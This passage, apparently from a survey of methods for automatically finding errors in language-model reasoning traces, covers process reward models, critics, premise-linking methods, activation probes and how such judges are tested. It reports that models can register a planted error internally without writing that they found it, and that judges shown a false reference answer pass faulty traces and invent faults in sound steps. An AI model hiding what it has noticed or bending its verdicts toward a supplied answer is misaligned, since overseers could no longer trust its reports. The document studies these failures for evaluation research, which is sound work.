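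The judge marks the first step that scores below a threshold as the first error. Suppose a model gives steps 0 to 4 of the cosine solution scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge correctly picks step 2. It would pick step 4 with a threshold of 0.3 and step 1 with a threshold of 0.95. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. For models that give numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the grade-school part of *PROCESSBENCH* and applied it to the harder parts, where it may not be the best one.

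A score near the threshold may be a confident estimate or close to a guess. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains the judge to give a second number, κ, which is larger when its score μ is more reliable. The judge then subtracts half of σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)) from the score. If μ is 0.55, the adjusted score is 0.43 when κ is 3 and 0.53 when κ is 99. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge would reject the step in the first case and accept it in the second.

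Scores after the first error are hard to interpret. OpenAI trained its model only on steps up to the first wrong one, so the model had no training target for later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the whole solution up to each step, and marks it as wrong at every step from the first error onward. Neither kind of score can show whether a later step makes a new mistake, so neither is enough to measure a carried-forward error rate. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) instead judges a step by the change in score since the end of the previous step. A step that only inherits a mistake should change the score little, while the step that made the mistake should lower it.

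Researchers also combine step scores into one score for the solution. OpenAI multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. This penalises long solutions, since twenty steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.54 even though no single step looks doubtful.

A process reward model takes little compute to run, but it outputs a score without any explanation or intermediate working. It has to recognise an error in a single pass, even one that would take several lines of calculation to find.

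### Critics and written checks

A critic gets the same text as a process reward model but can write before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave each model the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and asked for the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if there was none. They sampled each open model eight times and took the most common answer. Researchers can also ask a critic for a verdict on the whole trace or on one step at a time. They can change the prompt to have it assess any of the four criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, including coherence, which few other judges assess.

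A critic's explanation can help a reader check its verdict, but the explanation may also contain errors. QwQ-32B-Preview's critique of the cosine solution, described earlier, correctly names step 2 but says that the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) shows symmetry about 360°. The identity actually shows symmetry about 180°, which is the fact that step 2 misused. A test that scores only the step number would miss this mistake, just as a test of final answers misses bad steps in a solution. Critics can also get the output format wrong. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* reports that a model asked to score every claim in a trace sometimes returned the wrong number of scores.

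Some process reward models now also write a critique of a step and then use it to score the step, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one kind of model that gives only a list of verdicts and another that writes a rationale before each verdict. The second kind can redo a subtraction or try a formula on an example, but it generates much more text. The format can also limit what a model reports. For example, *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) generated training examples with a prompt that asks for a critique and a verdict on each step but tells the model to stop at the first incorrect one.

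### Linking each step to its premises

A judge that reads the whole trace can accept a wrong step because it agrees with an earlier mistake. For example, "the change is 6 euros" looks right after the false statement "four pens cost 14 euros". Under strict marking, the judge should reject the statement about the change, but to do so it has to detect the mistake in the total and take it into account. If it misses that mistake, it will also use the false total as evidence for later steps.

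Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by showing the judge less. Their method, PARC, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the trace up to each step and lists the earlier steps that serve as its premises.
2. The judge looks for mathematical errors in the step by itself.
3. The judge checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the trace.
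4. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program labels it an accumulation error.

The judge therefore never has to decide whether a mistake has carried over. The table shows the share of steps that each of two judges classified correctly in solutions that reached wrong final answers to grade-school problems.

| Judge | What it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
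|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises it had identified | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises it had identified | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the improvement in accuracy as 6 to 16 percentage points, but the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17 across all their models and problem sets. The loss came from the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy on correct solutions to competition problems fell from 91% to 51% when it was given only the premises. Larger models lost much less accuracy and identified premises more reliably. This reliability matters because a missing premise can make a good step look unsupported, while an extra one usually does little harm.

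The experiment changes more than the text the judge sees. The comparison judge chose among all the error types in one prompt, while PARC used separate prompts and a program to handle inherited errors. Some of the large gain in the last column probably comes from that program. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and people who checked 71 of them disagreed with 5 of the error labels.

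The same experiment gives some evidence on whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Using premises, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors and 65% in those with natural errors. However, the problems weren't matched for difficulty. The planted errors were added to solutions that had reached the right answer, while the natural ones came from problems the solver had got wrong.

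### Judging a step only from sound premises

ARES, the method introduced in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, removes doubtful statements before it judges the next step. It uses an entailment model, usually a prompted language model, to estimate the probability that a set of statements entails a claim. ARES scores the first step against the statements in the problem and keeps the step with a probability equal to its score, so it keeps a step with a score of 0.8 in about 80% of runs. It then scores the next step against whatever it has kept, and so on to the end of the trace. After many runs, each step's final score is the average of its entailment probabilities.

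The table applies this to three steps about Maya. The entailment probabilities are invented for the example.

| Step | Score with all earlier steps in view | ARES score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four pens cost 14 euros. | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2. So the change is 6 euros. | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| 3. So the change will buy two more pens. | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 |

ARES keeps step 1 in a tenth of the runs. In those runs, step 2 follows from step 1 and scores 1. In the others, only the problem remains, which implies a change of 8 euros, so step 2 scores 0. The average of 0.1 correctly shows that step 2 has no sound support.

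Step 3 gets a different result because it is true. When ARES has dropped the first two steps, the entailment model can still infer from the problem that 8 euros will buy two pens at 3 euros each. In the example, that inference has a probability of 0.9. Strict marking would reject step 3 because the trace derives it from the false figure of 6 euros, whereas ARES checks only whether the statements it has kept support the claim.

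The statistical guarantee says how many runs are enough. For a trace with m steps, it requires

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With at least N runs, every estimated score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the three steps above, with ε and δ both 0.1, N is 205. For ten steps it is 265, because N grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, ARES needed 3% to 31% of the calculated number, since many runs keep the same statements and their results can be reused.

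The "exact value" is the score the entailment model would produce after unlimited runs, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not the model's mistakes. If the model had given step 1 a probability of 0.9, step 2 would also have scored 0.9, and more runs would not have changed that.

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial logic problems in which the trace uses a rule that the researchers removed. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for sound and unsound steps, then averages the two results. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES scored 90.3 out of 100, against 62.8 for the same model judging the whole trace at once. On traces of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89 or above, while other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

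ARES's advantage nearly disappeared on more ordinary material. On PRMBench, ARES scored 64.0 and the judge that read the whole trace scored 64.3. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 70.8 and a simpler check against all the earlier statements scored 69.9. The paper's explanation is that inherited errors are less common in such traces and that annotators don't always mark them. ARES is therefore most useful for long deductions whose later steps rely heavily on earlier ones, provided the entailment model can judge each inference.

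### Reading the model's internal activations

The judges described so far read only the text. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect steps that introduce incorrect or unsupported information. They treated each sentence as a step and averaged its tokens' activations, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens carry more of the sentence's meaning. The training labels came from Claude 4.5.

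On three small open models, the probes reached AUCs of 87.8%, 86.7% and 93.3%. The accuracy figures are less informative. The probe for the third model classified 92.7% of steps correctly, but only 13.7% of that model's steps were wrong, so accepting every step would have given an accuracy of 86.3%.

Performance also depended on the step's position. For the Llama model, the AUC fell from about 89% in the first third of a trace to 82% in the last third. Yet with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe found only about one in three errors in the first third and more than 80% of those in the last. It would therefore miss many of the early errors that a first-error label is meant to locate. A lower threshold should catch more of them but would also flag more sound steps.

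A probe can run while the model is still writing and needs almost no extra computing, but it requires access to the model's activations and doesn't explain what is wrong with a step. Lu and colleagues trained their probes on labels from a text judge, so the probes are not an independent check on text judges.

Probes can also provide evidence missing from the text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and let the models continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek models reached a wrong result in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. A probe that read the activations for the final answer could distinguish these silent recoveries from ordinary correct runs almost perfectly.

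That result alone could mean that the probe was detecting the damaged trace. But Phan and colleagues also found differences between recovered and unrecovered runs, both of which contained planted errors. Adding the average difference between recovered and ordinary runs to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This suggests that a model can register an error internally without writing that it has found one. Without planted errors, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of runs for any of the four models tested.

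## Testing an automatic judge

To find out how much to trust a judge, researchers run it on traces that already have labels and compare its verdicts with the labels. The result depends on which measure they report, what they give the judge besides the trace, and how many of the labels are wrong.

### What the scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it does not flag. An item can be a single step or a whole trace. A judge can get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything, or perfect specificity by flagging nothing.

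In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues ran eight language models as judges on their 237 traces, of which 107 contained an error and 130 did not. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged 94.5% of the traces. It caught 104 of the 107 faulty ones, a sensitivity of 0.972 and the highest of the eight, but it also flagged 120 of the 130 sound ones, a specificity of 0.078. Only 46% of its flags were right, and 45% of all the traces were faulty, so a flag from this judge was almost no evidence of an error.

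This judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, is 0.525, while guessing gives 0.5. Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. In the same test, Qwen3-32B scored 0.528 and wrongly flagged 62% of the sound traces, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.540 and missed 66% of the faulty ones.

The "F1 score" that Zheng and colleagues use for *PROCESSBENCH* is

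2ab / (a + b)

The score is the harmonic mean of a, the share of faulty solutions for which the judge names the correct first error, and b, the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. It is low if either is low. The usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of flags that are right. On whole traces, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a usual F1 of 0.63, about what it would get by flagging every trace, but the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and specificity is 0.14.

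Pandit and colleagues call the harmonic mean "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion. They also count correct items as the positive class, so their "true positive rate" is a specificity. They report both averages, which is more informative than reporting either alone. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for the first error in each of their Olympiad-level proofs, its balanced accuracy was 49.4% and its harmonic mean was 2.5%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound proofs and found the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones.

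Exact localisation (*a* in the formula) is the hardest of these tests. The eight physics judges flagged 62% of the faulty traces on average but identified the correct step in 26%. If they had flagged traces equally often but picked steps at random, they would have identified the correct step in about 8%.

### Where judges stand

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested several 2026 models on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench is a set of 200 proofs held out from their own collection, half of which contain errors. IMO-GradingBench consists of human-graded proofs for Olympiad-level problems, and here a judge only has to say whether a proof deserves full marks. The last row shows results for a small open model that was not trained as a judge.

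| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench: every step labelled correctly | Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole proofs | *PROCESSBENCH*: harmonic mean | PRMBench: correct first error | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 58.4 |

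Each column uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a column. The frontier models score far higher than Qwen3-8B on the two human-labeled benchmarks of hard proofs. On *PROCESSBENCH*, whose solutions came from much weaker models, GPT-5.6 Sol is level with Qwen3-8B.

For comparison, these are some of the results that Pandit and colleagues published in 2025, when they introduced Hard2Verify:

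| Judge | Balanced accuracy on whole proofs | Balanced accuracy on the first error | Harmonic mean on the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 66.8 | 41.8 | 37.3 |

GPT-5's score of 89.7 is higher than any of the 2026 scores, but this is weak evidence that judges have stopped improving. Only about 42 of the 200 proofs are free of errors, so misjudging one of them lowers a judge's balanced accuracy by more than a point, and a score near 90 has a margin of error of about five points. The two studies also used different prompts, and GPT-5 had written some of the proofs it was judging.

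The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Asking the judge for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejected step as its answer raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy on the first error from 52.5 to 66.1. The same change lowered the harmonic mean for a smaller model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6.

The results on *PROCESSBENCH* are similarly puzzling. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The 2026 models in the table above all score below o1-mini. The 2026 study's stricter rule on justification may partly explain this. Whatever the cause, the benchmark is no longer much help in ranking the best judges.

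### When every judge makes the same mistakes

On PRMBench, an untrained model with 8 billion parameters found as many first errors as Claude Opus 5. The other frontier models and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on LeanPRM scored within about a point of them. When judges of such different ability get nearly the same score, something in the benchmark is most likely limiting them all.

The test problems themselves explain part of the limit. In Song and colleagues' set, 24% of the problems contain redundant or circular steps, and up to 8% may have a faulty planted change. A judge looking for false or unsupported steps has good reason to pass many of the redundant or circular ones. A judge that got every problem in both groups wrong and everything else right would score about 70%. Another 12% of the problems lack a necessary condition, which gives a judge no false statement to point to. Getting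 those wrong as well would lower the score to about 58%.

Even with these generous allowances, about ten points are unaccounted for, and some of them are probably real failures to find an error. A breakdown of the scores by category would show how much of the limit comes from each source. People scored 83.8 on PRMBench's standard measure, against 68.8 for the best model in the original paper, so the labels aren't arbitrary. However, that measure is too different from first-error accuracy to compare with the 48%.

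The second oddity is that GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) all mislabelled the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs in their original runs. If they had erred independently at their average rates, the expected overlap would have been less than one proof. Hard proofs would produce some overlap, as would blind spots shared by the three Claude models, especially since Claude models wrote the proofs.

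Two of the 26 also give reason to doubt the labels. In the proof about 1,985 numbers discussed earlier, the step labelled as the first error is true but only sketchily justified. All four models also accepted every step of the unfinished proof that ends by introducing the letter S. None of its steps is false, so labelling the last one wrong is a convention. But a judge that accepts the whole proof fails to detect that it never reaches its conclusion.

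Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a longer-trained version of their 4-billion-parameter judge, which labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly as the dataset does. Such a small model is unlikely to be better at mathematics than the four large ones, and on 12 other proofs it was wrong where all four were right. In one of these, it accepted an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which a few lines of expansion would have exposed. Its success on the 26 therefore looks more like familiarity with the dataset's conventions, which it had learned in training, than skill at finding errors.

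The audit of LeanPRM described earlier also cast doubt on many of the "incorrect" labels. But the auditor was Claude Opus 5, one of the four judges, so the audit can't establish which is right when that model's verdicts differ from the labels. Somebody would have to read the 26 proofs to find out.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, did read some disputed cases from IMO-GradingBench. They looked at proofs that the benchmark counts as correct but a judge had rejected, and sorted the judge's objections:

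| Judge | Cases reviewed | Judge mistaken | Minor slip | Serious error, missed by the graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The samples are small, and the reviewers were assessing their own checking method, but the difference between weak and strong judges is too large to dismiss. A weak judge that disagrees with the label is usually wrong, whereas when a strong judge reports an error in a proof labelled correct, there is a good chance that the error is real. The strong judge's true specificity is therefore higher than the value measured on the benchmark.

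Mistaken labels are common enough that other researchers now look for them systematically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists planted errors and mistakes copied from older datasets among the recurring causes. *RankJudge* (2026) starts its manual checks with the items that nearly all judges get wrong, because these are the most likely to be mislabeled.

Bad labels don't explain all of the judges' misses. In 19 of the physics study's faulty traces, the labels from the human annotators, the AI debate and the final decision all mark the same step. The judges found that step 38% of the time, compared with 26% for all faulty traces. They still missed most of these errors, which are probably also the most obvious ones.

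### What a reference answer does to a judge

Yeadon and colleagues tested how giving a judge the benchmark's reference answers affects its judgments. They showed the eight judges the same traces under different conditions, using a corrected reference answer wherever they had found a mistake in the original. The figures are averages over the judges.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
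|---|---|---|
| The problem and the trace | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The same, with the reference answer presented as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The same, with the reference answer presented as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the answer known to be correct | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Both sensitivity and specificity rose from the first row to the third, so the judges didn't improve just by flagging more traces. But a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged a trace whenever its final answer differed from the reference would have scored 0.888. It would have caught all 83 traces with a wrong answer and raised no false alarms, but missed all 24 traces that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning.

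The judges' improvement followed the same pattern. On traces with a wrong answer, the certified reference raised sensitivity by 0.299, and all eight judges ended between 0.855 and 0.988. Qwen3-32B had been barely better than guessing without the reference, but with it nearly matched Claude Fable 5. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a hidden error, sensitivity changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), which is compatible with a real decline, no change or, at most, a very small improvement. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer doesn't make the reasoning sound.

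The traces compared so far might differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested seven of the judges by keeping each trace fixed and changing only the answer that the prompt described as correct.

In one version, the judges saw 82 traces with wrong final answers, and each wrong answer was presented to them as the correct one. The share of traces they flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer as the reference, and 0.389 lower than with no reference. The judges also passed traces whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge working without a reference had named exactly the right step. The judges passed 2 of these when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

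In the other version, they took 50 sound traces and told the judge that another model's wrong answer to the same question was correct. The share flagged rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the judge reported an error in an earlier step rather than in the final answer. A judge primed to find an error can apparently produce a specific criticism of a sound step.

The best judges were as vulnerable to the false reference as the others. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces without a reference and 19% with the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

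Relying on a trusted answer can be reasonable, because a trace that disagrees with a correct reference contains an error or a false premise. But the resulting score combines checking the reasoning with comparing two answers, and only checking the reasoning is useful when nobody knows the answer. References are also sometimes wrong, and a model may give the same wrong answer as the reference.

A full reference solution gives a judge more information than a final answer does. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* compared the grades of 14 models with those of human experts, using a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Without a reference, the best model reached 0.53. Adding a reference solution and marking scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, though some smaller models did worse. No model reached 0.70, while agreement between two experts was 0.76. The gain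 may not carry over to ordinary proofs, because the faulty proofs were altered versions of the reference solutions, so a judge could find some errors by comparing the texts.

### False alarms over many steps

A judge that checks one step at a time can raise a false alarm at every step. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 per step and its false alarms are independent. It will accept a sound ten-step trace with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so it will reject about 40% of such traces. With thirty steps, it will reject about 79%. To accept 95% of sound ten-step traces, it would need a specificity of about 0.995 per step. If false alarms tend to occur in the same traces, it will reject fewer sound traces.

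False alarms also make it harder to locate real errors. If the first error is in step 6 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will flag an earlier step in 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵). It can therefore locate the first error exactly in at most 77% of such traces, even if it never misses an error.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed their judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for whole traces, and exact localisation fell from 0.261 to 0.196. False-alarm rates that look harmless on single steps can add up over a trace, which was a serious problem for some judges but hardly one for others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected about 82% of the sound traces. Claude Fable 5 had a specificity of 0.967, about the same as when it read whole traces and equivalent to 0.997 per step for a ten-step trace.

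The experiment changed several things at once. The judges made more decisions, and they could no longer see the later context or the final answer. It is still the closest of these tests to how a judge would work while a model is writing, before there is a final answer.

### Judges marking their own model's work

A model that checks its own work may repeat its mistakes or favor its own style. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps it had written and 85% of the correct steps by GPT-5. It was also worse at finding errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two writers. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so they may just have been harder to spot. Every judge was best at catching the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers.

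The physics study found no consistent preference. Without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity to errors was 0.081 lower for its own traces than for other models' traces, and with one it was 0.089 higher. When Claude Fable 5 judged traces by the older Claude Opus 4.7, its sensitivity was 0.071 higher without a reference answer and 0.121 lower with one. The samples were too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.2, so a moderate bias is still possible.

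Pandit and colleagues also report that models usually label more of their own steps correctly than they write correctly, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But if 60% of a model's steps are right, a judge that accepts every step will label 60% correctly. Doing better than that shows some ability to find errors, but not that finding them is easy.

### Repeated judging

A judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, but taking the majority verdict over several runs does little to improve error detection. Pandit and colleagues combined between 4 and 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B and saw no meaningful gain over a single one. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its harmonic mean on single steps from 59.7 to 70.9. In the Olympiad grading study, the most common of 16 grades agreed with the experts about 5% better than a single grade did, and the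 main benefit was more stable grades.

Suppose a judge detects a particular error in 40% of its runs and raises a false alarm on a sound proof in 5%. If the judge runs three times independently and the majority decides, it flags the error only 35% of the time, less often than a single run. If a single flag is enough to reject the proof, it catches the error 78% of the time, but its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14%.

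Huang and colleagues build their method on this rule. In its most efficient form, the judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, this raised GPT-5-mini's sensitivity from about 0.66 to 0.82 and lowered its specificity from 0.92 to 0.85. Some of the lost specificity is probably due to bad labels, judging by their review of disputed cases. Repeated checks can't catch an error that the judge misses every time, and with a weak judge, the added false alarms may outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

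### A test protocol

A researcher who wants to use a judge on a new collection of traces could test it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from that collection and have people label it before the judge sees it. With 100 faulty traces and a sensitivity near 0.8, the margin of error is about eight points either way.
2. Keep traces on which the labellers disagree instead of discarding them, and report them separately.
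3. Give the judge the same marking rules as the labellers. Choose the prompt and any threshold on other traces.
4. Run the judge without the reference answer. If it will have one in use, test that as well, and include some false answers to see how far its verdicts depend on them.
5. Run it as it will run in practice, with the same number of repetitions and either whole traces or single steps. Count unusable replies as failures. On Hard2Verify, one 8-billion-parameter judge gave them for 9% of the proofs.
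6. Report sensitivity, specificity and exact localisation separately. Split sensitivity into traces with wrong answers and traces with right ones.
7. Put the scores beside those of a judge that flags everything and, where there are reference answers, a program that only compares final answers.
8. If several traces answer the same question, treat them as a group when calculating the margin of error, because they tend to be easy or hard together.
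9. Have someone reread the cases in which the judge and the label disagree, without knowing which verdict came from which. Reread some cases of agreement too, since correcting only the disagreements can only raise the judge's score.
10. Include traces from several model families, and give separate results for those from the judge's own.

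## Turning step labels into an error rate

Researchers can compute several error rates from the same step labels, and these rates can differ widely. The six invented traces below use carried-forward marking, so every step marked wrong contains a mistake of its own.

| Trace | Number of steps | Wrong steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | right |
| B | 4 | 2 | right |
| C | 4 | none | right |
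| D | 5 | 3 | wrong |
| E | 10 | 3, 6, 7, 9 | wrong |
| F | 5 | none | right |

Six of the 30 steps are wrong, so the step error rate is 20%. Three of the six traces contain a wrong step, so 50% of the traces are faulty. Four traces have a right answer, and one of them (B) contains a wrong step, so 25% of the right answers come with an error in the reasoning.

The step error rate of 20% is the chance that a randomly chosen step is wrong. Trace E has a large effect on it because that trace contains a third of the steps and four of the six errors. Averaging the error rates of the six traces (0, 25%, 0, 20%, 40% and 0) gives 14%, which is the average share of a trace's steps that are wrong. Either figure is reasonable, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

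The fourth quantity is the chance of a first error at step k, given no earlier errors. Statisticians call this the hazard, written h(k). It is the number of traces whose first error is at step k, divided by the number that reach step k with no earlier errors.

| Step k | Traces reaching it without an error | First errors at this step | h(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
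| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the traces of 14 models. The analysis needs only first-error labels. These labels can't give a step error rate, because the steps after the first error are unlabeled, but they do give an average hazard. In the example, annotators who stopped at each first error would read 19 steps and find three errors, which gives an average hazard of 16%.

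### From steps to whole traces

Suppose that each step has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happened before it. The first step is right with probability 1 − e, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The expected share of faulty traces is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 2% chance of error, about 33% of 20-step traces (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 87% of 100-step traces contain at least one error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the share of error-free traces is at most exp(−en), where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. For the 20-step example, this bound is 67%.

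Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(1 − e). For a success rate of one half, this is about 34 steps at a 2% error rate, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving an already small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at the same success rate.

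The formula predicts how many traces contain an error, not how many end in a wrong answer, since a model may repair its mistake. It also needs the right value of e. In the Olympiad-level proofs that Pandit and colleagues labelled, 42% of steps were wrong under strict marking, and the average proof had 9.3 steps. With those numbers, the formula predicts that 99% of the proofs are faulty, but only 79% were. The prediction is too high because the strict rate includes inherited errors, which make it much higher than the chance of a first error. Step rates can also make a model look better than its complete proofs do. Pandit and colleagues found that more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 proofs were right throughout.

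The hazard gives a version of the formula that doesn't assume a constant rate or independent errors. The chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

In the invented example, the chance of completing five steps without an error is 5/6 × 1/2 ≈ 42%, so 58% of five-step traces should be faulty. Only 50% of the actual traces are faulty, partly because trace A ended after two steps, before the error-prone third step. The 58% estimate assumes that A would have been as likely to make an error at that step as the traces that continued.

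### Why the error rate is not constant

Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to make errors cluster. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 4% of steps on the other half. Its step error rate is 2%, but only 28% of its 20-step traces will be faulty, not the 33% expected if every step had a 2% risk. The hazard also falls, from 2% at step 1 to about 1.3% at step 20, because the traces still free of errors are increasingly those on easy problems, even though the risk within each trace stays constant.

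One error can also make another more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that a model tracking an exact state through a series of moves was more likely to get a step wrong if it had got the previous one wrong. This raises the step error rate but not the share of faulty traces, because a trace is already faulty after its first error.

The chance of a first error at each step may also rise as the trace gets longer. In the same study, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. With a constant error rate, 78% at 10 moves would imply 47% at 30. Guo and colleagues fitted a rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. With that rising rate, only about half of traces would get through 22 steps without an error, compared with 64% at a constant 2%. But they fitted the curve to final results, not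 to labelled steps, so some of the rise may be due to other differences between short and long puzzles.

Sinha and colleagues measured the change more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They used carried-forward marking for each update. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

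To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models showed almost no drop when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the history did not include these models' earlier reasoning, and they worked out each turn without referring back to previous answers, so the result doesn't show that they are unaffected by errors earlier in the same trace.

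Those models also made few errors on simple steps. GPT-5 could add as many as 2,176 numbers in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the error rate was constant and the models corrected none of their errors, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 2,000.

Dividing the work differently can also change how errors accumulate. A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make about a thousand mistakes in the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of that length without a mistake by having separate model calls vote on each move. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that long runs of simple steps need to be broken up. A single-call error rate can't predict the performance of a system that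 checks each step before continuing.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the labels come from an automatic judge, the share of traces it flags is usually not the share that are faulty. Let t be the true share. The judge flags some of the faulty traces, as given by its sensitivity, and some of the sound ones, as given by its specificity:

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

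Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

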